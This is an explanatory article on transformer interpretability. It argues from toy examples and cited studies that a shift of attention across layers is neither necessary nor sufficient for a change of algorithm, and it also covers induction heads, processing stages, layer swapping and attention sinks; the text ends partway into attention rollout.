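# Does a shift in attention across a transformer's layers mean the algorithm has changed?

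## What is an attention shift, and what would count as a change of algorithm?

A transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all large language models, processes a sequence of items, such as the words of a sentence, through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention combines information from different positions in the sequence, giving each position a numerical weight. Researchers can record these weights as a model runs, and they often find that most of the weight falls on one set of items in the early layers and on a different set in later layers. An attention shift is a difference of this kind between layers. Some researchers take it as a sign that the model has switched algorithms. Whether they are right depends on what the weights measure and what counts as an algorithm.

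### How information moves through a transformer

A transformer first splits its input into a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, each with its own position. In models that also accept images, patches of the image become tokens too, with positions alongside the text. The model keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each position, called the residual stream, and each layer adds its output to it. An early layer's output remains available to later layers unless a later addition cancels it.

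The main parts of a layer are several attention heads, which work in parallel, and then a feed-forward block, a small network that transforms the vector at each position. *A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination* (2026) states as a lemma that feed-forward blocks and normalisation (a rescaling of the vectors) act on each position independently, so a difference at one position can reach another only through attention. People who want to know where a piece of information came from therefore tend to start with the attention weights.

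A head applies learned matrices to the residual stream. At the position that does the reading, *i*, this gives a query vector $q_i$. At every position *j* that *i* can read, it gives a key vector $k_j$ and a value vector $v_j$. (In a model that generates text from left to right, a position can read itself and everything before it.) The head then computes

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

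where *d* is the length of the query and key vectors. The left-hand formula is a softmax: it turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. These weights are the attention pattern. The vector $o_i$ is the head output, and one more learned matrix maps it into the form that the head adds to the residual stream at *i*. The division by $\sqrt{d}$ serves training. Without it, as *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026) explains, the products would grow with the length of the vectors and push the softmax into a region where the gradients that drive learning almost vanish.

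Queries and keys determine how much weight each position gets in the average, value vectors determine what each position contributes, and the output matrix determines how the result affects the residual stream. An attention plot shows only the weights $\alpha_{ij}$, so a large weight does not necessarily mean a large transfer of information.

Each attention weight also depends on the scores of the other positions. If a head can read three positions with scaled scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the third score rises to 2 and the others stay the same, the first position's weight drops to 0.42, although nothing about that position has changed. A position's curve in an attention plot can therefore fall just because another position's score rose.

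### Measuring a shift

To measure a shift, researchers sort the input positions into groups and add up the weight that each group receives. *On the Limits of Token Reduction for Efficient Unified Vision Language Training* (2026) defines a group's attention allocation as its fraction of the total attention at a given layer. For a group *S*, a reading position *i*, *H* heads and *N* prompts, a common version is

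$$\text{share}_\ell(S) = \frac{1}{NH}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{j \in S} \alpha_{ij}^{(n,\ell,h)}$$

and the shift is the change in this number as the layer $\ell$ increases.

In *LayerCake*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) describe a clear attention shift in LLaMA 2 7B, a language model with 32 layers, on questions from the TruthfulQA benchmark. They sorted the tokens of each question into punctuation, conceptual tokens such as "popular" and "Japan", and functional tokens such as "the" and "in", then recorded the attention weights from the first token of the answer to each group. Punctuation received the most weight in layers 0 to 4. Weight moved gradually towards conceptual tokens from layer 5 to layer 16, away from them up to layer 27, and back towards them in the last four layers. Functional tokens received little throughout. Wu and colleagues named the four stretches of layers structural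 encoding, semantic grounding, semantic consolidation and final prediction, but these names are an interpretation of the measured weights, and other names would also fit.

"Shift" is also a slightly misleading word because it suggests that one thing moves, while the curve compares different heads in different layers. Each layer's heads have their own learned matrices and their own way of scoring positions, and head 5 in layer 3 has no special tie to head 5 in layer 20.

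Several measurement choices can create or hide a shift. The most common is averaging over heads. *Gaze Heads* (2026) scored all 1,152 heads of a vision-language model (one that takes images and text) with 36 layers of 32 heads each. The score measured how closely a head's attention follows the part of the image that the model is describing. Most heads scored 0.05 or less, but a small group, mainly in layers 20 to 28, scored far higher, some above 0.5. If two heads in a layer went from 0 to 0.5, the layer's mean would rise by about 0.03, which is easy to miss on a plot. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) reports the maximum over heads in each layer for this reason, but a single unusual head can then determine the shape of the whole curve.

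Averaging over prompts can produce a pattern that no prompt has. If the weight jumps from punctuation to content words at layer 6 in half the prompts and at layer 14 in the other half, the average between those layers shows an even split. A reader might infer a stage in which the model combines the two, though no single run contains one. Reporting how many individual examples follow the average helps prevent this mistake. *Readable Yet Unpredictable* (2026) does this for a different layer-by-layer quantity, the model's preference for one answer over another.

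In many models, the first token takes a large part of the attention weight. Wu and colleagues found this in nearly every layer, and they counted the marker that opens the input as punctuation. *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)* (2025) instead sets attention to that marker to zero and rescales the rest. This choice can affect whether the measurements show a shift. Suppose the opening marker takes 0.20 of the weight in one layer and 0.90 in a later one, while content words take 0.48 and then 0.06. In the raw figures, the content words' share falls sharply, but once the marker is removed and the rest rescaled, it is 0.60 in both layers.

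Whether a shift is visible also depends on how the tokens receiving attention are grouped. In *Back to the Question*, Huynh, Cohen and colleagues (2026) asked the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL a question about one image and added irrelevant images to the prompt. About 10 to 15% of the question tokens' attention went to images, and this total barely changed as images were added. The relevant image's share of that total fell from 0.57–0.66 with one irrelevant image to 0.23–0.39 with five, but a plot of total attention to images would not show this fall. Some of the fall is expected from adding images, since an even split would give 0.50 and 0.17.

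### What makes two procedures the same algorithm

Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside trained networks, often describe a network as carrying out an algorithm, a series of steps that turns an input into an output. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) uses a more precise definition, in which an algorithm consists of a set of intermediate quantities, a function that produces each one from the input and earlier quantities, and an ordering of which quantities must come before others.

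One of their test tasks shows what the definition distinguishes. The task is to decide whether *n* numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to *n*. One procedure sorts the list and checks that neighbours always differ by the same amount. Another replaces each number with the count of smaller numbers in the list, then looks for repeats. For example, 3, 1, 2 becomes 2, 0, 1, which has no repeats, while 1, 2, 2 becomes 0, 1, 1, which has one. The two procedures give the same answer on every list, but their intermediate quantities differ because only the first produces a sorted list.

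How different two procedures look, however, depends on how finely they are described. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *When are two algorithms the same?*, use the example of Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor. The version in most textbooks divides and keeps the remainder: from 48 and 18 it gets 12, then 6, and stops because 6 divides 12. Euclid's own version repeatedly subtracts the smaller number from the larger, so it passes through 30 on the way from 48 to 12. The two are the same algorithm if the description is "replace the larger number by what is left after taking out the smaller as often as possible", but they differ if it lists every step, because only Euclid's version produces 30. On a machine that can divide only by repeated subtraction, the textbook version also produces 30, and the difference disappears. Blass and colleagues conclude that there is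 no all-purpose relation of "same algorithm", and that a useful one will depend on the purpose.

Sun and Toneva prove that any two neural networks with the same outputs on a task count as equivalent if the level of description can be chosen freely. They prove this by describing each network as a single step from input to output, which leaves nothing to tell them apart. So a claim that the algorithm changed means nothing until whoever makes it specifies which intermediate quantities count. Once a level is fixed, comparisons can be informative. Sun and Toneva built 600 networks based on six procedures for the rearrangement task, four using sorting and two using counting, and compared the networks' internal vectors. The vectors differed between sorting and counting and, to a lesser degree, among the sorting procedures. On a similarity score from 0 to 1, the sorting procedures averaged 0.43 with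 one another and 0.01 with the counting procedures.

### Three different claims about change

"The algorithm changes" can mean that it changes between layers of one run, between inputs, or between separately trained models. Evidence for one of these claims often doesn't support the others.

An attention shift most readily suggests the claim about layers, which concerns a single pass through the network on a single input. A network that sorts its list in the early layers and checks the sorted list in the later ones does different things at different depths, but it runs one algorithm throughout. For the algorithm to change, the later layers would have to drop the sorted list and, say, start counting smaller numbers from the original input. Attention could shift from one layer to the next in either network.

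The claim about inputs concerns a single trained model given different inputs. *On the Limits of Token Reduction for Efficient Unified Vision Language Training* compares answering questions about images with generating them. In question answering, the share of attention on image tokens drops sharply in the deeper layers, while in generation it stays high throughout. This difference might reflect two procedures, or one procedure with a branch ("if the task is to generate an image, keep attending to image tokens"). Which description fits depends, again, on the level of description. Neither implies that the model switches procedures partway through a run.

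The claim about models compares networks trained separately. The best-known case is addition on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 gives 2. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) reports that small networks trained on this task arrive at different algorithms, including the two in its title. Both kinds of network place each number at a point on a circle, but Clock networks then add the two angles, whereas Pizza networks average the two points. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, accept that the circuits differ but argue that both carry out the same algorithm at a more abstract level, much as a program can run the same graph search with a queue or a linked list. Even if the Clock and the Pizza are different algorithms, it does not follow that either network changes its procedure while it runs.

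Arguments of this last kind also use attention weights. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* finds that models fine-tuned with relevant documents in the prompt later put more attention weight on the documents they receive, and concludes that the training changed the computation at test time. The computation must have changed in a broad sense, since the attention weights differ. But a model can rely more on a source while following the same series of steps, so the finding doesn't show whether the algorithm changed.

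### Why an attention map is an observation

A causal claim about attention is a claim about what would have happened if the weights had been different. An attention map can't establish this, because it only records the weights from an undisturbed run. Suppose a head in layer 12 puts most of its weight on the word "Japan". Later layers may depend on what that head writes, or they may ignore it because another head has already supplied the same information. The map is identical in both cases. In *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) therefore treat attention plots as a source of hypotheses, to be tested by removing or altering a head and observing what happens to the output. *Readable Yet Unpredictable* similarly cautions that low attention to an image in its own plots does not prove that the model ignores the image.

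An attention map alone can make an input seem less influential than it is. Huynh and colleagues found that adding five irrelevant images lowered Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy by 13.1 percentage points. Yet at the position from which the model produces its answer, more than 90% of attention went to text, and the extra images raised the share on all images only from 3.6% to 5.1%, averaged over layers. That position can get image information indirectly, from question tokens that attended to the images in earlier layers, and its own attention weights don't show this. To find out whether this route mattered, Huynh and colleagues had to block it and run the model again.

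## Can one unchanged algorithm make attention move from layer to layer?

Yes, as a running sum shows. The task is to replace each number in a list with the total of all the numbers up to and including it. A network can do this by doubling how far back each position attends from one layer to the next. In the first layer, each position adds the number one place back to its own. In the second layer, it adds the partial sum two places back, and in the third, the partial sum four places back. A position with nothing that far back adds zero.

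| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 2 | 6 |
| After layer 1 (reads 1 back) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 14 | 11 | 8 |
| After layer 2 (reads 2 back) | 3 | 4 | 8 | 9 | 11 | 19 | 17 | 22 |
| After layer 3 (reads 4 back) | 3 | 4 | 8 | 9 | 14 | 23 | 25 | 31 |

Position 7, the last one, starts with 6. It reads position 6, which holds 2, and gets 8. It then reads position 5, which by now holds 14, the sum of the inputs at positions 4 and 5, and gets 22. Finally it reads position 3, which holds 9, the sum of the first four inputs, and gets 31.

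A transformer needs only one head per layer for this. Each head puts all its weight on one position and adds the partial sum there to what the reading position already holds:

$$s_i^{(\ell)} = s_i^{(\ell-1)} + s_{i-2^{\ell-1}}^{(\ell-1)}$$

where $s_i^{(\ell)}$ is the partial sum at position *i* after layer $\ell$. The operation is the same in every layer, and only the distance changes. Yet an attention plot for the last position would show all the weight jumping from position 6 to 5 to 3. The weight has to move, because reading position 6 again in layer 2 would count its input twice.

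Reading one place back and reading two places back are different operations if described finely enough, but by that standard, a program that works through a list with a counter would switch algorithms every time the counter went up.

The example is built by hand, though some trained models show the same scheme. A network might use doubling because it can then handle a list of 1,000 numbers in only ten layers.

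### Induction heads

In an induction head, the kind of work changes between layers as well as the distance, which is all that changes in the running sum. An induction head continues a pattern that appeared earlier in the text, so that after "Maria Lopez met Maria" the model predicts "Lopez". *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a two-layer mechanism that is particularly important for in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up new associations from its prompt without changing its weights.

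Treat each word of the example as one token and number the positions from 0 to 3. The mechanism then works as follows:

1. In an early layer, a "previous token" head at each position reads the position just before it and records the token there. Position 1 ("Lopez") now also holds the information that "Maria" came before it.
2. In a later layer, the induction head at position 3 forms its query from its own token, "Maria". The keys come from the records made in the early layer, so the best match is position 1. The head copies "Lopez" from there.

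Position 3 attends to position 2 in the early layer and to position 1 in the later one. The early head selects a position by distance and the later head by content, and the two heads write different information. They still form one procedure, because the later head can find its match only by using what the early head wrote.

*Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) calls this version K-composition, because the early head's output feeds the later head's keys. In the alternative, Q-composition, the early head at position 3 attends to the earlier copy of its own token at position 0 and records that location. The later head uses the record as its query, attends to the next position, 1, and copies "Lopez". Both versions end with position 3 attending to position 1, but K-composition stores the preceding token at every position, while Q-composition stores the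 location of a match. Because these intermediate quantities differ, the two versions are different algorithms under Sun and Toneva's definition, though neither changes during a run.

Real models depend on these heads. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) set the output of every induction head to zero while models predicted synthetic token sequences. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance. A 3-billion-parameter model did much worse but stayed above chance, so it probably had another way to find the answer. Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen other heads had little or no effect.

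Induction and doubling can also work together. In *k*-hop induction, the task is to repeat the lookup *k* times, each time starting from where the last one ended. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) proves that a transformer with one head per layer can do this in $\lfloor \log_2 k \rfloor + 2$ layers, which is 8 layers for 100 hops. If every position already holds the result of two hops, a position can get the result of four by reading what is stored where its own two hops end.

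### Reading the same position for a different purpose

Conversely, attention can stay on one position while the operation changes. For example, in a slower way of computing the running sum, each position holds a total and an item to pass on, both of which start as its own input. In every layer, each position reads the item held one place back, adds it to its total, and keeps it as the next item to pass on. Position 7 reads position 6 every time, receiving 2, 9, 5, 1, 4, 1 and 3 in turn, and its total reaches 31 after seven layers.

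Seven more layers could start again from the original inputs and pass them along in the same way, but keep the largest item instead of adding. In layer 1, position 7 reads the number 2 from position 6 and adds it to its own 6 to get 8. In layer 8, it reads the same number from the same position, compares it with its own 6, and keeps the 6. The item 9 arrives in layer 9 and stays the largest. The attention pattern is identical in all fourteen layers.

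If the network drops the total and outputs only the largest number, it has switched algorithms. If it outputs both, calculating the total and finding the largest number are two parts of the same algorithm.

| | Operation stays the same | Operation changes |
|---|---|---|
| **Attention moves** | Doubling: position 7 reads positions 6, 5 and 3, and adds each time | Induction head: position 3 records the previous token, then matches and copies from position 1 |
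| **Attention stays** | Slow running sum: position 7 reads position 6 in seven layers, and adds each time | Sum, then maximum: position 7 reads position 6 in fourteen layers, adding in the first seven and comparing in the rest |

Only the bottom-right example in the table could count as a change of algorithm, and its attention plot would show no shift. An attention shift is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a change of algorithm.

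In trained models, clear examples of the bottom-right case are harder to find. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) reports a near example in Llama-3.3-70B, a language model with 80 layers. In layer 36, 18 heads pushed the model towards a particular output and 20 pushed it away. This shows that heads at the same depth can have opposite effects, but the counts don't establish that those heads read the same positions.

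### Stages of processing in language models

For large language models, the best-known claim about changes with depth is that processing goes through stages. Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, proposed four:

- **Detokenization:** early layers combine neighbouring tokens into units such as whole words and names.
- **Feature engineering:** the next layers work out properties of the text, such as which sense of "bank" a sentence uses.
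- **Prediction ensembling:** from about the midpoint, many components together turn these properties into candidates for the next token.
- **Residual sharpening:** the last layers suppress unlikely candidates.

As part of their evidence, Lad and colleagues measured how much weight each layer puts on the previous 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 tokens, and found that attention becomes less local with depth. This fits a stage in which early layers join up neighbouring tokens. But attention also becomes less local in the doubling example, where the operation never changes. The weight on the previous two tokens would be 1 in the first layer, 1 in the second and 0 in the third. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) also point out in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* that less weight on nearby tokens might mean only that the model is taking in more distant context or spreading its attention over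 more tokens.

Evidence other than averaged attention weights also supports the stages. Lad and colleagues found that probes for word sense did best in the middle layers, and that neurons which raise the probability of particular tokens appear around the midpoint and peak at about 85% of the model's depth. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) described how detokenization works in twelve models from eight families. Even this one stage involves different operations, with attention bringing in a signal from the earlier pieces of a word and the feed-forward block then combining it with the current piece.

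### What deleting and swapping layers can show

Lad and colleagues also deleted one layer or swapped two neighbouring layers in GPT-2 and Pythia models, without retraining. They measured how often the altered model's top prediction matched the original's, and used KL divergence (which is zero when two distributions are identical) to measure how far its next-token probabilities had moved. The models kept 72 to 95% of their original top-prediction accuracy. Changes to the first layer were catastrophic in every model, while the middle layers tolerated both changes, with swapping doing less harm than deletion. This extended an earlier finding in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) that deleting any single layer except the first barely affected predictions.

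Even if a model still works after its middle layers are swapped, those layers may do different things and follow a definite procedure. The doubling network is an example. If its three layers run in reverse order, the last position reads positions 3, 5 and 6 and holds 7, 17 and 31. The partial sums change, but the answer is still right. Yet every layer is necessary. Without the middle layer the answer is 13, and with a copy of the first layer in its place the answer is 29. In the induction head, by contrast, swapping the two layers makes the matching head run before there are any records to match.

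*No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, measures this distinction in real models. One test swaps two layers to see whether their order matters. The second overwrites one layer with a copy of another to see whether the copy can do the same job. In Llama-3.1-8B, neighbouring layers did well on both tests. Overwriting gave a KL divergence below 0.05 for 27 of 31 pairs, and swapping did less damage than overwriting for every pair. In Qwen3-8B, swapping was again much less disruptive than overwriting, but overwriting never gave a divergence below 0.10. Many of Qwen's neighbouring layers therefore resemble those of the doubling network in that they can be swapped more easily than they can replace each other. The resemblance is only partial, because some of Qwen's layers are nearly dispensable. Deleting layer 17 raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by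 only 2.5%.

Tolerance to swapping layers also has limits. In *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025), swapping single layers did little harm to a conventionally trained model, but swapping blocks of eight middle layers reduced its performance to random. *When Does Depth Help?* (2026) reordered all the layers in models that make predictions from tables of data. Shuffling the layers lowered average accuracy over 60 datasets from 0.806 to 0.650, and reversing them lowered it to 0.682. These results are consistent with a coarse order in which a middle layer's general region matters a lot but its exact position matters little.

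Two separate experiments on Qwen3-8B point to the same boundary. Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026) skipped or repeated every possible block of consecutive layers in *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*. Accuracy collapsed when a block contained layers from both sides of layer 6, but skipping layers past layer 25 made little difference. Garcia found that deleting layer 6 raised perplexity by 73.9%. Westerhoff and colleagues describe their result as correlational, and it comes from one model and one benchmark. Such a boundary shows that the layers on either side depend on their place in the sequence, but it doesn't show what they compute.

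### Do the later layers use what the earlier ones produced?

To tell whether the stages are steps of one algorithm, it helps to know whether later layers build on earlier results. Csordás and colleagues tested this by skipping a layer *s* and measuring how much the contribution of each later layer *l* changed:

$$\frac{\lVert (h_{l+1}-h_l)-(\bar h_{l+1}-\bar h_l)\rVert_2}{\lVert h_{l+1}-h_l\rVert_2}$$

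Here $h_l$ is the residual stream entering layer *l* in the normal run, and $\bar h_l$ is the same quantity in the run with the skipped layer. A value of 0 means that the skip did not change what layer *l* did.

In Llama 3.1 70B, skipping a layer in the first half of the network changed what later layers did much more than skipping one in the second half, although layers in both halves mattered equally for the model's output. When Csordás and colleagues skipped layers only at earlier tokens, skipping those in the second half barely affected later tokens, apart from a few layers at the very top. They conclude that the first half gathers and combines information, and that the second half mostly refines the current prediction. The main plots use only ten maths problems, but they show the largest effect found, which makes it less likely that a rarely used connection was missed.

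They also found no sign that harder problems use more of the network's depth. Questions with more reasoning steps, and maths problems rated as more difficult, didn't shift the work to later layers. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) likewise found no such shift with difficulty, and none in models trained to write out long chains of reasoning. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) reports that models settle easy predictions, such as function words, in early layers, and content words and recalled facts in later ones. This doesn't contradict the other findings, because a model can run the same sequence of steps on every input and still reach an easy answer before the sequence ends.

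Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, go further and argue that most middle layers do nearly the same job. In the language model Pythia-410m, the first and last layers turned the residual stream by large angles, while the middle layers turned it by small and similar ones for 99.6% of tokens. Across models, the part of the prediction error that depends on depth was roughly inversely proportional to the number of layers. Liu and colleagues explain this as averaging, in which many similar layers each make a slightly different error and the errors partly cancel. If they are right, attention could shift across the middle layers while the kind of work stays the same. The evidence for this is indirect, because two layers can turn a vector by the same angle and compute different things, and the small networks that Liu and colleagues trained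 to test the explanation had no attention.

On this evidence, the stages look like steps of one procedure. Combining word pieces, working out their meaning and choosing a next token are different operations, as matching and recording are in an induction head, but each supplies something the next one needs. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that even models that run the same layers in a loop repeat comparable stages in every pass. The best candidate for a real break is the midpoint that Csordás and colleagues found, where layers largely stop building on one another. The layers after it still use the information the first half left in the residual stream, so they continue the same procedure.

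## Why can attention weights differ from the information a head moves?

Suppose a head gives one position an attention weight of 0.9 and another a weight of 0.1, and their value vectors have lengths of 0.1 and 5. The first position then contributes a vector of length 0.09 to the head's output, and the second contributes one of length 0.5. The second contribution is more than five times as large, although an attention plot would suggest that the head reads almost entirely from the first position.

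Attention weights can also differ from the information a head moves because, after the first layer, each position holds information from other tokens. Both effects vary with depth, so correcting for them can remove an attention shift or reveal one.

### Measuring contributions instead of weights

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring the length of what each position contributes. The output matrix $W_O$ can stretch or shrink a value vector before it reaches the residual stream, so they include it:

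$$c_{ij} = \lVert \alpha_{ij}\, W_O v_j \rVert = \alpha_{ij}\,\lVert W_O v_j \rVert$$

They applied this measure to BERT, a language model that reads text in both directions, using 992 pairs of paragraphs from Wikipedia. Earlier studies had found that BERT's heads put large weights on commas, full stops and the separator token that marks the end of each paragraph. These tokens generally contributed little, because large weights tended to go with short vectors. The rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for separator tokens and −0.06 for ordinary words. This helps explain an earlier finding that changing the weights on the separator did not affect BERT's predictions.

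Vector length also carried information that the weights did not. Rarer words had longer vectors (a rank correlation of 0.75), while the weight a word received was almost unrelated to how common it was (0.06).

In a German-to-English translation system, Kobayashi and colleagues used attention to match each English word with its German counterpart. Choosing the German word with the largest contribution instead of the largest weight lowered the error rate in the best layer from 29.8% to 25.0%. The heads' attention also shifted across layers, from the German word for the English word just read ("ein" for "a") in earlier layers to the German word for the next English word ("Schüler" for "student") in later ones. This shift appeared in the contributions as well as the weights, so differences in vector length did not create it. It still doesn't show that the algorithm changed, since both lookups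 could be steps in one translation procedure.

A contribution's length doesn't indicate its direction. Two contributions of length 0.5 cancel out if they point in opposite directions, and a long one has no effect if later layers don't use the part of the residual stream that it changes. Large contributions can also fail to show which words correspond in meaning. When Kobayashi and colleagues matched German words to the English word about to be produced, the layer with the largest average contributions had an error rate of 83.0%, compared with 41.4% in the best layer.

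### How attention sinks form

An attention sink is a position that draws heavy weight from many others, whatever it contains. In most language models, the sink is the first token. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) found that 99% of heads in LLaMA3-8B gave the first token an average weight above 0.3. The figure was still 91% with random tokens as input. Yet the first token's value vectors were much shorter than those of other tokens. Its key vectors were also short, but they pointed in nearly the same direction as other tokens' queries, so the attention scores were still high.

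Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced how this happens in Llama and Qwen models:

1. The first token can attend only to itself, so attention acts on it in the same way in every prompt and pushes its vector towards a particular direction.
2. A feed-forward block in an early layer responds strongly to that direction and adds extreme values to a few coordinates of the residual stream.
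3. Later layers normalise the vector before reading it. Because a few coordinates dominate, the result is nearly the same whatever the token was.
4. The key vector is therefore nearly constant as well, and many heads have queries that match it.
5. Near the end of the network, one or a few blocks add opposite values, which cancel the extreme ones.

Whether the extreme values appear depends far more on a word's position than on the word itself. In the seven models tested, more than 98% of the vocabulary produced them when placed first. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also reports that these values appear abruptly in a single layer and that their direction stays stable in later layers.

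Sinks can form without extreme activations, though. Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models with different kinds of normalisation, which reduced the largest activation from 3,818 to between 92 and 520. In these models, 42 to 61% of heads had a sink, compared with 46% in the standard model.

GPT-2 forms its sink in another way. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, traced it to a learned constant in the queries. This constant matches the first position's encoding (the vector that marks a token's place in the sequence) after the first feed-forward block transforms that encoding. Replacing the first position's encoding with the second's reduced the average weight on the first position from 0.563 to 0.017. Blanking out the first token itself left the weight at 0.561. Many other models develop sinks without such a constant in their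 queries, so the same attention pattern can come from different circuits.

### What sinks are thought to do

The leading explanation is that sinks let a head move almost no information. Softmax weights must sum to one, so a head can't give every position zero weight, but it can put its weight on a position with a tiny value vector. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) describe a head in the language model Gemma 7B that responds sharply when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the first token. In their example, the first token had the shortest value vector and the apostrophe had the longest.

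Ran-Milo (2026) proves in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* that some tasks require a sink. In one such task, the model must output the average of the preceding tokens when a trigger appears and zero everywhere else. A one-layer softmax model with a small enough error must, with high probability, put nearly all its attention weight on the first token at every position without the trigger. For deeper models, the proof guarantees this only at one or more positions in at least one layer. Attention whose weights need not sum to one can do the task without any sink. Similarly, Gu and colleagues found that replacing softmax with unnormalised sigmoid attention prevented sinks in trained language models of up to 1 billion parameters.

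Barbero and colleagues argue that it is useful for a head to do nothing because repeated averaging would otherwise make the vectors at different positions too similar. When they changed one word in a prompt, such as "greatest" to "best", the change spread further through Gemma 7B if they removed the marker at the start of the text. Larger models should have stronger sinks if they are right, and the share of heads with a very strong sink rose from 46% in Llama 3.1 8B to 78% in the 405B version.

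Some sinks do carry information, however. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) found two kinds of sink that look alike in the attention maps of vision transformers, which process images as sequences of patches. "No-op" sinks had value vectors less than a fifth as long as normal, while "broadcast" sinks had value vectors of normal length and added nearly the same vector to every position. Setting a no-op sink's value vector to zero barely changed the model's final description of the image, but doing the same to a broadcast sink changed it substantially. Replacing a broadcast sink's vector with one from another image did much less damage than inserting an ordinary value vector, so these sinks broadcast largely the same information for every image.

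Fesser and colleagues also trained models with a gate that lets heads suppress their own output. No-op sinks fell from 0.25 per image to none, as expected if heads had used them to do nothing. But broadcast sinks rose from 0.09 to 3.80 per image, so removing one kind of sink can increase the other.

### How a growing sink can look like a new procedure

*Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, describes how layers 0 and 1 of Llama-2-7B attend mostly to recent tokens, while deeper layers concentrate on the first token across all heads. Sun and colleagues found that the extreme values in this model come from the feed-forward block of layer 1, so the heads in layer 2 are the first that can use them. Layer 2 is also where attention moves to the first token. This timing suggests that the shift mainly reflects heads gaining a place to put unused weight, rather than the model switching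 from reading local context to doing something else.

Averaging over heads makes the effect look larger. For example, ten heads in one layer might put all their attention on the previous token. In the next layer, three heads do the same, while the other seven attend to the first token because they have no useful information to move. The average weight on the previous token falls from 1 to 0.3, although the three active heads perform the same operation as the heads in the layer before.

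The formation of an attention sink may also explain part of the boundary at layer 6 of Qwen3-8B, where deleting or skipping layers did unusual damage. Sun and colleagues found that this model's extreme values come from the feed-forward block of its seventh layer, which is layer 6 if the count starts at zero. Deleting that layer would therefore disrupt the sink that later heads rely on, which could do a lot of harm even if the layers on either side were part of the same procedure.

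Sinks can also shift attention in the middle of a network. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) identified weaker sinks in 11 model families. These sinks arise mainly in middle layers and last for varying numbers of layers. In the vision transformers that Fesser and colleagues studied, the main sink moved from the classification token in early layers to image patches in deeper ones. In one of these models, no-op sinks were concentrated in the early and middle layers, and broadcast sinks in the deeper layers. The function of the sinks in that model did change with depth, but the evidence for this came from value vectors and interventions.

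Discarding the first token doesn't always solve the problem. *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2026) reports that the sinks in the translation model NLLB-200 are language tags and punctuation marks, wherever they appear. Some newer models have a separate learned parameter to absorb unused weight, but *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) notes that the first token in DeepSeek-V4 can still receive a lot of weight. The same paper recommends looking for components with a high attention weight and a short value vector. This would find no-op sinks but miss broadcast sinks, whose value vectors have normal lengths.

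The same check could help interpret the "structural encoding" stage that Wu and colleagues described in LLaMA 2 7B, where punctuation, including the opening marker, received the most attention weight. If the value vectors at those positions are short, much of that weight may carry no information.

### Attention to a position is not attention to its original word

After the first layer, the vector at a position mixes information about its own token with whatever attention has added. For example, an induction head attends to "Lopez" because the vector there records that "Maria" came before it. A plot labelled with the original words wouldn't show this reason.

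Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, separate this effect from the attention pattern. They first calculate what a head would output if it behaved as it does on average for the tokens in the prompt. Part of the difference from its actual output comes from unusual attention weights, and this is the only part an attention map can show. The rest comes from value vectors that differ from the usual ones for those tokens because of context.

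Early in training, replacing every head in three Pythia language models with its average behaviour did not change their prediction error. The replacement began to affect the error around the time that induction heads appeared, as the vectors at each position came to depend more on context. In a fully trained model, a head can therefore put the same weight on the same word in two prompts but move different information.

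Information can also travel through several positions without a clear attention peak at its source. The blog post *Attention Weight Is Not Information Flow* describes a toy model that looks up the bit at a given memory address. Flipping that bit changed the output about 99.5% of the time, while flipping any other bit changed it about 0.5% of the time. For most addresses, though, the final position put little attention on the correct memory cell, because the information had moved towards the final position over several layers.

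### Tracing attention through several layers

Attention rollout and attention flow, which Abnar and Zuidema introduced in 2020, try to trace attention back to the original tokens. Rollout treats each weight as the proportion of one position's content that goes into another. It averages the weights over heads to get a matrix $\bar A^{(\ell)}$ for each layer, then multiplies the layers together:

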